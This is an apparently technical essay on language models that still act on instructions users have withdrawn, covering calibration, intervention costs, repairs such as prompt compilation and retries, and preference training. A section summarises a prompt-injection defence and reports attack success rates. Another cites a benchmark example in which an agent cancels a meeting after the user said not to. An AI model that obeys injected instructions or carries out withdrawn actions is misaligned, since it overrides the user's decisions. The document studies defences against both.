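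A repeat measurement can still be useful. Any score calculated before generation is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it can't be used to predict which response will relapse. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) shows for reasoning problems that such a score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 among attempts at the same problem and can at best rank problems by their true rates. A developer deciding whether to rewrite a prompt needs that rate, but catching an individual relapse requires a checker on the finished draft.

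It is still unclear whether the developer has to probe each conversation to learn the rate. If some tasks provoke more relapses than others, a table of tasks would give the same information without probing. Comparing probing with a score based only on the task and the number of clauses would settle this. The number of clauses doesn't vary in Zhu's main set, so the score would have to rank those dialogues by task alone. Zhu ran the same 67 tasks with two and with eight added requests, and each task's relapse rate in those runs could serve as its score for the 134 dialogues with five. This should need no new model calls, because Zhu released the records of the runs.

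The task seems to matter. Relapses did not change between two requests and eight in 21 of the 67 tasks. Relapse was so rare with two requests that most of these 21 probably had none at either load, even though the average at eight was 40.3%. If the score from tasks alone came close to 0.897, the probe would add little in this setting, but if it stayed near 0.65, the probe must be measuring something about the individual dialogue.

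The 0.897 alone is not enough to answer the question, because it comes almost entirely from comparing dialogues on different tasks. If about 31 of the 134 dialogues relapsed, there are 31 × 103 = 3,193 ways to pair a relapsing dialogue with a clean one, and at most 31 of those pairs, or 1%, share a task.

Reaching Zhu's AUROC threshold of 0.70 would not show that the probe adds information, since a score that ignores the probe might reach it too. Knowing only whether the cancellation was immediate or delayed would give an AUROC of about 0.62, if the dialogues relapsed at the rates Zhu found elsewhere for those two kinds of script. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) show how strong such a baseline can be. On 2,840 runs by seven coding models, predictors that used the agent's steps reached an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.63, while the share of 16 other models that had failed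 the same issue reached 0.92. Adding a predictor's score to that share and the model's identity changed the AUROC by less than 0.02 in all 18 versions they tried. A sample of 134 dialogues is probably too small to establish that a difference in AUROC is that small, but it could reveal a large one.

Zhu's result covers one model, one domain and one kind of clause. It can't be repeated on the two stronger models with the existing scripts, because those models never relapsed. A harder test would let the conversation change between the score and the outcome, with real replies from the model and further edits from the user. Varshney and Yadav's conversations include both, along with different clauses and two other models that relapse often enough to study.

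### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every risk estimate leaves it unchanged. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that AUROC can't separate well-scaled probabilities from overconfident or underconfident ones. That requires checking calibration, for example whether about 30% of the dialogues with a stated risk of 30% relapse.

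The difference has practical consequences in medicine. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two formulas for predicting ten-year risk of heart disease, tested on two million British patients. Their AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.771 and 0.776, but the formula with the higher AUROC overestimated risk. If doctors treated men with a predicted risk of 20% or more, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated formula.

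Small samples make the relapse rate measured by a probe too extreme to use directly as a probability. Suppose every dialogue has a true relapse rate of 5%, and the developer uses the share of relapses in ten responses as the risk. About 9% of dialogues will show two or more relapses by chance, so the developer will estimate their risk at 20% or more, at least four times the true rate.

A score can also lose its calibration in a new setting. Van Calster and colleagues warn that a formula developed where a disease is common may overestimate risk where it is rare. Suppose a score is well calibrated on Zhu's delayed scripts with five added requests, where 23.8% of solutions relapsed, and a developer applies it to conversations with two added requests, where 1.1% relapsed. If the score separates relapsing from clean conversations equally well in both settings, a stated risk of 50% would correspond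 to a real risk of about 3% in the second.

The Brier score, a common measure that reflects calibration, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a relapse, 0 otherwise). Lower is better, but a score is hard to interpret without a reference. A constant forecast of the base rate π scores π(1 − π), which is 0.181 at a base rate of 23.8% and 0.011 at 1.1%. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) estimates how likely coding agents are to fail. Its method reached an AUROC of 0.77, but its Brier score of 0.101 was only about a fifth lower than a constant forecast's. In the 6,727 agent runs, features of the current run improved the AUROC but left the Brier score at 0.103.

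Zhu reports no calibration for the risk score, and the test was too small to measure it well. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggestion that a precise calibration curve needs at least 200 cases with the event and 200 without. At a base rate of 23%, reaching 200 relapses would take about 870 dialogues.

AUROC also conceals how often an alarm is right, because it doesn't depend on how common relapse is. If an alarm catches a share t of relapses and goes off for a share f of clean dialogues, its precision is

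precision = tπ / ( tπ + f(1 − π) )

Suppose t is 85% and f is 20%, roughly what a score with an AUROC near 0.9 allows. The table shows the results for 1,000 dialogues at each base rate.

| | Base rate 23.8% | Base rate 1.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues that relapse | 238 | 11 |
| Relapses caught | 202 | 9 |
| Relapses missed | 36 | 2 |
| False alarms | 152 | 198 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 57% | 4.5% |

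The score is equally good at ranking in both columns, but at the lower base rate, 21 of every 22 alarms are false. For half of the alarms to be correct at that base rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to below 1%. The developer can move the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but will then miss more relapses. The right balance depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

### Reading a count of zero

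When a model never relapses in a test, the developer can still work out how high its true rate might be. If the rate is p and the responses are independent, the probability of seeing no relapse in n responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that remains plausible. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is close to

p = 3/n

which statisticians call the rule of three. It gives the limit of about 0.5% for Qwen3-max and kimi-k2.7-code.

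The more alike the responses to each task are, the higher the real limit is. If each task either always or never provoked a relapse, Qwen3-max's 600 responses would amount to 67 observations, and the limit would rise to 3/67, or about 4.5%. The real limit is probably well below that, because relapse also varies between responses to the same prompt, but 0.5% is the most favourable estimate.

A clean result is much stronger evidence against common failures than against rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares how probable a clean result is under two possible failure rates. By that method, 600 independent responses without a relapse are about 20 times as likely at a true relapse rate of 0.5% as at 1%. They are only 1.35 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so they hardly help distinguish those two rates. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 clean responses,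 and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000.

How much the count means also depends on whether the test could have detected a relapse. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of drug trials that report no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. In kimi-k2.7-code's discarded first run, between 13% and 29% of replies to the original conversations were empty, depending on the load, so a count of zero would have meant less. Zhu's checker looks for an exact name, so a model that wrote the same empty function as `sanitize_arguments` instead of `sanitize_args` would count as clean.

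### Human labels in place of the checkers

Zhu also used the human labels from the test of the checkers to check ReBIND's diagnoses. Zhu ran the labels, in the original order, through the same stopping and classification rule, and 32 of 35 confident diagnoses came out the same. With so few cases, the true agreement could be anywhere from about 78% to 97%.

The replay shows that replacing the checkers with people would rarely change a diagnosis. It can't show that the diagnoses are right, because both versions use the same responses and cut-offs. If chance produced an unusual run of passes, human labels would lead to the same wrong diagnosis. Worst-case accuracy in Zhu's simulation was only 71.2% even though the verdicts had no errors, so most wrong diagnoses probably come from small samples rather than faulty checkers. A developer could test for this by rerunning the whole probe with new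 responses and counting how often a clause gets the same diagnosis.

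## Deciding when and how to intervene

A developer who expects a relapse can change the prompt, check the draft and request another, or let the response go out. Intervening makes sense when the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost. With p for the predicted probability of a relapse, r for the share of relapses the repair removes, L for the cost of one relapse and C for the cost of the repair, the rule is

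p × r × L > C

Suppose a leftover function wastes 20 cents' worth of a user's time, and a repair that prevents 90% of relapses costs one cent. The repair pays for itself once the probability of a relapse, p, exceeds 1/(0.9 × 20), or about 5.6%. If the relapse instead deletes files that cost $50 to restore, the threshold falls to about 0.02%.

### Repairs can spoil good responses

This rule treats the repair as harmless to responses that didn't need it. If it spoils a share d of the responses that would have been clean, and each spoiled response costs H, the developer needs

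p × r × L > C + (1 − p) × d × H

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, work out the case in which the repair costs nothing to run and a spoiled response is as bad as a failed one. The condition then reduces to

p > d / (r + d)

If a repair spoils 20% of good responses and rescues 20% of bad ones, it helps only when failure is more likely than success.

Their experiments show how much d can matter. They trained a small model to monitor AI agents and predict which runs would fail, with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64.0% of the time without interventions and at most 38.5% of the time with them. GLM-4.7's success rate was 70.3% without interventions and between 66.7% and 70.3% with them.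 The predictor was less accurate for MiniMax than for GLM, but Vasudev and colleagues attribute MiniMax's drop mainly to how poorly it performed after interruptions.

The interventions helped only where agents nearly always failed. In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the tasks. Intervening turned 12% of the failures into successes but 56% of the successes into failures, so it raises the success rate only when agents fail more than 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, of tasks. The pilot's failure rate was slightly above that threshold, so the predicted gain was small. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best statistically significant result was a rise in success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

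Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot like this before any deployment. The developer runs the same tasks with and without the intervention and counts how many it rescues and how many it spoils. Fifty conversations are usually too few to estimate the relapse rate r, since a rate of 1% would produce an average of one relapse in every two such pilots. But the pilot would still show whether the repair often spoils good responses, which matters more when relapses are rare.

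### What each repair removes

Zhu compared several repairs on the same conversations with Qwen3-8B, which wrote one solution each time. Two of them add a sentence to the conversation, and both sentences name the cancelled function. The revocation note reminds the model that the user has revoked the requirement and tells it to follow the latest requirements. The replacement note says the function is no longer needed and tells the model to write lean code without any helper function that isn't still required.

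Compilation goes further by discarding the conversation and sending the model a new specification containing the task and a numbered list of the clauses in force. The specification omits both the cancelled request and the message cancelling it.

| Repair | Relapse rate | Share of relapses removed | Change in average score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | | |
| Irrelevant note | 14.0% | None | |
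| Revocation note | 8.7% | 36% | −0.005 |
| Replacement note | 4.7% | 65% | −0.003 |
| Compilation | 0.0% | All | −0.034 |

The evidence for the revocation note is fairly weak. Its effect was 4.8 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 8.5), but a stricter test, which counts only the tasks that improved or worsened, gave an adjusted p-value of 0.083. The replacement note did better, perhaps because it bans extra helpers in general and an extra helper was the only unwanted behaviour tested. The small score losses for both notes could be due to chance.

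The result for compilation is much firmer, since it stayed at zero for another 2,968 solutions in the tests that varied the number of added requests. This is expected because the compiled prompt is almost the same as one from a user who never asked for the function.

With compiled prompts, Qwen3-8B's share of unparseable solutions rose from 0.2% to 6.0%, which probably explains part of the lower score. The problem was worse with kimi-k2.7-code, which used up its output limit on reasoning and returned nothing. Even after Zhu raised the limit, about 20% of the replies to compiled prompts in a pilot were empty, so Zhu abandoned that part of the test.

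Compilation also loses anything that isn't in the ledger. Zhu's scripts contained little besides the task and the requests, but a real conversation may include background facts, a half-finished program or a reason for an unusual choice. A developer can keep this material by copying it into the specification, but might also copy traces of the withdrawn clause. If the ledger misses a clause, the model can't recover it from the older messages.

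### Checking the draft and trying again

In a separate experiment, Zhu allowed the model up to three attempts at each solution. After a failed attempt, the software sent a short report of the violations and asked for a complete new solution. When the checks covered only the clauses in force, 25.0% of the final solutions relapsed, compared with 2.5% when the checks also covered the withdrawn clause. Compilation reduced the rate to zero, but the further gain in the paired comparison was only 1.2 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from checking for the withdrawn clause.

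The violation report may not be essential. If each attempt relapsed independently 25% of the time, all three attempts would relapse in 0.25³, or 1.6%, of cases. Relapse is more common on some tasks than others, so the rate with plain retries would be somewhat higher, close to what Zhu observed. A developer could test whether the report matters by retrying without it.

Zhu also tested whether it helps to match the repair to the problem. All three versions started from a compiled specification and allowed retries. The first added nothing else and had a final pass rate of 91.0%. The second repeated clauses in a final checklist, whatever had gone wrong, and reached 90.0%. The third used the checklist when the model had missed a clause, and started the reply with a code marker when the previous attempt hadn't parsed. It reached 89.3%. Zhu concludes that choosing the repair adds less than 1.3 points,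 if it adds anything.

The third version chose its repair by the type of violation in the last attempt, not by a probe's estimates of adherence and incremental effect, so the comparison did not fully test the five diagnostic states. Only 9% of solutions still failed with plain retries, which left little to improve. None of the versions produced a relapse, so the comparison doesn't show which repair works best against relapse. It is still unknown whether an "inert" clause benefits from a different repair than an "underpowered" one, and developers have no evidence yet that they need to distinguish the two.

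### Why a list of withdrawn rules backfired

Varshney and Yadav got much worse results when they told a model what the user had withdrawn. Their list with a "do not follow" section raised Llama's relapse rate from 13.0% to 38.0%. A list of only the active rules had no clear effect. Across seven comparisons with two models, some of them reruns, its effect on the relapse rate ranged from a 2.6-point decrease to a 2.1-point increase.

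The list of active rules contains the same information as a compiled specification, yet compilation eliminated relapse and the list did not reduce it. The difference is probably due to the rest of the prompt. Zhu's specification replaced the conversation, while Varshney and Yadav placed their list before every user message and left the conversation intact, including the original request and any replies that had followed it. If the earlier lists also stayed in the prompt, those from before the cancellation still showed the withdrawn rule as active. Running the same list on one model, with and without the old conversation, would show whether this explanation is right.

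Naming a withdrawn clause helped in one study and did harm in the other. Both studies left the old conversation in view, so its presence can't explain the difference. The studies also differed in model, kind of clause and amount of text, and the wording may matter too. In Zhu's note, the same sentence names the function and states that the user has revoked it. An item such as "use bullet points" under a "do not follow" heading could still read as an instruction.

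Rana's experiments with forbidden words partly explain why bans fail. Qwen2.5-7B broke the ban in 5% of samples when the word's probability without the ban was below 20%, and in 44% when it was 80% or more. In the second group, the ban lowered the word's probability by 90 percentage points where it worked but by only 19 where it failed. Most failures therefore happened because the ban had too little effect, not because the ban itself led the model to use the word.

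The exceptions were among the questions where the banned word was unlikely. The ban failed for 62 of these 1,004 questions, and in those cases it raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average.

Withdrawn clauses may work in a similar way. An old request makes the behaviour more likely, and a note has to overcome that effect. Compilation removes the request, so there is little left to suppress. A long list of withdrawn rules may also bring back behaviours the model had already dropped. Rana tested one-word answers, so this is only a plausible reading of the other two studies, but it supports keeping tombstones in the ledger and out of the prompt.

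A list of active rules can still be worth adding. It raised persistence, and the share of conversations with no broken clause and no relapse rose from 29.0% to 39.0%.

### Training the model to let go

A developer who can train the model can also try to reduce relapse with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses to make the better one in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. Varshney and Yadav first trained Llama to track and follow changing instructions, which raised its relapse rate to 24.6%. They then collected 931 pairs of its own responses, each pair answering the same conversation. In about 70% of the pairs, one response enacted a withdrawn rule and the other followed the current rules. In the rest, the worse response broke an active rule. Direct preference optimisation on these pairs took 17 minutes on two graphics processors and cut the relapse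 rate to 9.4%.

The examples of relapse were essential, because relapse rose to 28.4% when every pair instead contrasted a response that broke an active rule with one that followed it. Training on single instructions also increased relapse.

The improvement over the untrained model is modest and varies between runs. In a second run on Llama, relapse fell from 12.4% to 9.7%, which could be chance. On Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 23.0% to 14.4%.

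The trained Llama also got worse on other tests of instruction following. On IFEval, a test of single instructions, the share of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 72.5% to 66.0%. On Multi-IF, where users add instructions but never withdraw any, its accuracy at the third turn fell from 40.0% to 33.6%. Averaging the trained and the original weights recovered most of this loss, but relapse went back up to 15.2%. Mixing ordinary instructions into the training data might avoid the trade-off, but Varshney and Yadav didn't try it. A developer with only black-box access can't use this method unless the provider offers preference training.

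### What the repairs cost

In Zhu's tests, delivering a solution with compilation used 1.49 times as many tokens as delivering one without it. The ratio might be lower in a long conversation, where a short specification would replace a long history. A one-sentence note adds very few tokens. Probing used about 15 times as many tokens as solving the task.

The number of tokens used by checking and retrying depends on how often drafts relapse. If each attempt relapses with probability p and the limit is three attempts, retrying adds p + p² attempts on average. At a relapse rate of 13.5%, that is 0.15 extra attempts, so retrying uses fewer tokens than compilation, which adds the equivalent of 0.49 attempts. The two methods use the same number of tokens at a relapse rate of about 36%.

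The next table shows an example where a response costs one cent and a relapse costs the user 20 cents. Each figure is the average cost per response, in cents, of the repair plus any remaining relapses. The shares of relapses removed come from Zhu's tests, with 90% for checking and retrying.

| Approach | Relapse rate 13.5% | Relapse rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2.70 | 0.20 |
| Replacement note | 0.94 | 0.07 |
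| Check and retry | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Compile every time | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Probe before every response | At least 15 | At least 15 |

Checking and retrying is cheapest at both relapse rates. Compilation costs slightly more at the higher rate, and at the lower rate it costs more than the relapses it prevents. At these prices, it breaks even at a relapse rate of 0.49/20, or about 2.5%. Probing before every response isn't worthwhile at either rate, because even at the higher one it costs over five times as much as doing nothing.

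The table excludes unparseable solutions. Suppose nobody catches them and a program that doesn't run costs five times as much as a stray function. The additional failures then cost about 5.8 cents per response, and compilation breaks even at a relapse rate of about 31%. In practice, a parser can catch them for almost nothing, and a retry usually fixes them. Retries reduced the share of unparseable solutions from compiled prompts to 3.0%.

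The ranking changes when a relapse is expensive. If each relapse costs $50 and the relapse rate is 13.5%, the relapses that remain after checking and retrying would still cost about 68 cents per response, so compiling first and then checking is easily worth the extra half a cent.

### When a prediction is still useful

If a program can check the finished draft, the developer no longer needs to predict a relapse. The result of the check replaces p with a value close to 0 or 1, and the repair affects only drafts that fail. Vasudev and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agents. They find that interrupting runs would have gained only 4 to 8 percentage points even with a perfect predictor, and they favour choosing among finished attempts. Predicting a relapse before generation can still help in four situations.

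If an application displays text as the model writes it, a check on the finished draft comes too late. The developer can instead predict which conversations are high-risk and hold back only those responses for checking, so that most users keep the live display. A false alarm then delays a good response by a few seconds but can't spoil it. The prediction can be crude, such as a count of how many similar requests surround a cancelled one.

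Irreversible actions are another case for intervention. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which an agent asks whether to cancel a team meeting. The user agrees, then notices in the same message that an outside partner is involved and tells the agent not to cancel. The agent cancels the meeting anyway. Wang and colleagues constructed this record and inserted the error deliberately, so it illustrates the failure but doesn't show how common it is.

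A second model that reads the response as it is generated would be a poor safeguard. Wang and colleagues cut off records of unsafe runs right after the first risky action and mixed them with partial records of safe runs. GPT-5.5, which had the best overall score, recognised only 45% of the unsafe records and wrongly flagged 13% of the safe ones. The models had to detect many kinds of error, not just the following of withdrawn instructions, but they could already see the risky action in the text.

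Checking the proposed action is more reliable. Before the agent's software runs the command that cancels the meeting, it can look in the ledger for a clause that forbids this and, if it finds one, block the command. This works only if the ledger recorded the user's change of mind, which is easy to miss in the middle of a message. Asking the user to confirm is a sensible fallback, and predicting how likely an error is can limit the number of questions. If a wrong cancellation costs $50 and a question costs five cents of the user's time, asking is worthwhile whenever the probability of an error exceeds 0.1%.

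Predictions also help when no simple program can check the clause. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, tested a model judge in place of such a program. Given ten instructions at once, Llama-3.3-70B followed 66% of them. When it rewrote each response five times and the judge picked the best version, the figure rose to 70%, compared with 75% when exact checkers chose among rewrites. The judge was right about 73% of the time, and its errors eliminated about half of the possible gain. Up to 7 of 538 responses no longer answered the user's question after rewriting.

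The test used models from 2024 and covered instructions in force, not withdrawn ones. But its results suggest that a retry guided by a judge will remove far fewer relapses than the 90% that Zhu's exact checker removed. Elder and colleagues also found that explaining each violation to the model slightly reduced the benefit. If judge calls or human reviews are expensive, developers can use a prediction to reserve them for the conversations with the highest risk.

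The last situation is when many responses can share one diagnosis. A company might use the same long instructions for thousands of customers, or generate hundreds of reports from one conversation. Probing costs 15 times as much as a response, and compilation adds 0.49 times the cost of a response, so a diagnosis has to serve at least 31 responses before it costs less than compiling each one. This assumes the diagnosis always shows that compilation is unnecessary. If a quarter of the responses still need it, the minimum is 41. A diagnosis is no longer valid once the user makes another change or the provider updates the model, because either can change the relapse rate.

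### Thresholds with a guarantee

The rule gives a threshold for p only if the risk score is a well-calibrated probability. When it isn't, the developer can choose a threshold based on how it would have affected past cases. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Doomed from the Start* to stop agent runs early when they are likely to fail. They mainly want to avoid stopping runs that would have succeeded, so they set the share of successful runs that must be allowed to finish.

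At each of the first six rounds, a small classifier computes a risk score from the agent's internal state, and the software stops the run if the score is above that round's threshold. The thresholds have to be chosen together because their combined effect depends on whether they stop the same runs. If two rounds would each let 98% of the successful runs continue, together they may let through anything from 96% to 98%. Ruan and colleagues therefore try thousands of combinations on past runs, keep the one that saves the most computation while letting enough successful runs finish, and can then test it on fresh runs.

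In their best case, Qwen-2.5-7B playing a crafting game, this saved 60.2% of the generated tokens with a target of leaving 90% of successful runs uninterrupted, and 45.0% with a target of 95%. A version that used only token probabilities and visible behaviour, such as response length and error messages, saved 24.8% in the same game at the 95% target, compared with 42.2% for a version that used only the model's internal state. Developers with black-box access can expect results closer to 24.8%.

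The final test on fresh runs provides the guarantee, using the same calculation that bounds the relapse rate when no relapses are observed. If the sample contains 149 successful runs and the system stops none of them, we can say with 95% confidence that it will leave at least 98% of successful runs alone. Guaranteeing 99% at the same confidence takes 299 successful runs with none stopped. If the system stops even one, the same guarantee requires a larger sample.

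For relapse, the developer can use this arithmetic to guarantee that a repair leaves at least 98% of clean responses unchanged. This takes 149 clean responses without a false alarm, which are easy to collect. To guarantee that the alarm catches at least 90% of relapses, the developer needs 29 relapses, all of them caught. Collecting 29 relapses takes about 120 responses at the 23.8% relapse rate from Zhu's delayed scripts with five added requests, but about 2,600 at the 1.1% rate with two. When relapses are rare, a developer can therefore limit the damage from false alarms long before being able to guarantee that the alarm catches relapses. Both guarantees hold only for new conversations that resemble the sample.

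### Influence itself as the trigger

A developer can also intervene because the wrong text is driving an action, without estimating how likely a failure is. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, use this idea against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for an agent in a web page, an email or other outside text. Their system works in four steps:

1. Wait until the agent proposes an action with serious consequences, such as sending a message or changing a file.
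2. Remove the user's request, then each piece of outside text in turn, and measure how much less likely the proposed action becomes per token.
3. If a piece of outside text has more influence than the user's request, have another model strip the hidden instructions from it.
4. Blank out the agent's reasoning since it first read that text, and let it choose an action again.

An adjustable margin in the third step controls how cautious the system is. A larger margin triggers the cleaning even when the outside text has slightly less influence than the request.

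In a test, attacks that adapted to the conversation succeeded against an undefended Gemini 3 Pro 88.9% of the time, and 3.7% of the time with this defence. The agent's success on ordinary tasks fell only from 73.6% to 71.0%, though it took 1.38 times as long. A classifier that scanned all the text for attacks also stopped most of them, but it reduced success on ordinary tasks to 55.1%. Intervening only when the influence measurement triggered it avoided most of that loss.

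Kim and colleagues compute the influence scores on a smaller open model as a stand-in, because most commercial providers don't return the necessary probabilities. Stand-ins with more than 12 billion parameters worked almost perfectly. Approximate scores are enough for this defence because it only has to detect when one piece of text clearly dominates. Chlenski and colleagues found that open models often differ from commercial ones in which sentences matter, but that stand-ins are more reliable when one sentence clearly dominates.

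The same test might work for withdrawn instructions. Before an irreversible action, the software could compare the influence of the withdrawn request with that of the clauses in force, and hold the action if the withdrawn request has more. Nobody has tried this. Removing the original request may change little, probably because the agent's own notes repeat it. Kim and colleagues met a similar problem. Attacks succeeded 1.75% of the time when they cleaned the outside text but left the agent's reasoning in place, and 0.29% when they also blanked out the reasoning.

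### A procedure

1. Keep a ledger with a checker for every withdrawn clause, and leave the withdrawn clauses themselves out of any list shown to the model.
2. Estimate what a relapse would cost, and what it would cost to spoil a good response.
3. Hold every irreversible action until a check against the ledger passes or the user confirms it.
4. If a program can check drafts before delivery, check all of them and retry those that relapse.
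5. If that isn't possible, or a relapse would be very costly, compile the conversation when the ledger contains everything the model needs. Otherwise, add a one-sentence note saying what to do instead.
6. Try the repair on a sample of conversations, with and without it, and count the relapses it removes and the good responses it spoils.
7. Probe only when one diagnosis will serve dozens of responses, or when a relapse would cost far more than the probe and no cheaper check exists.
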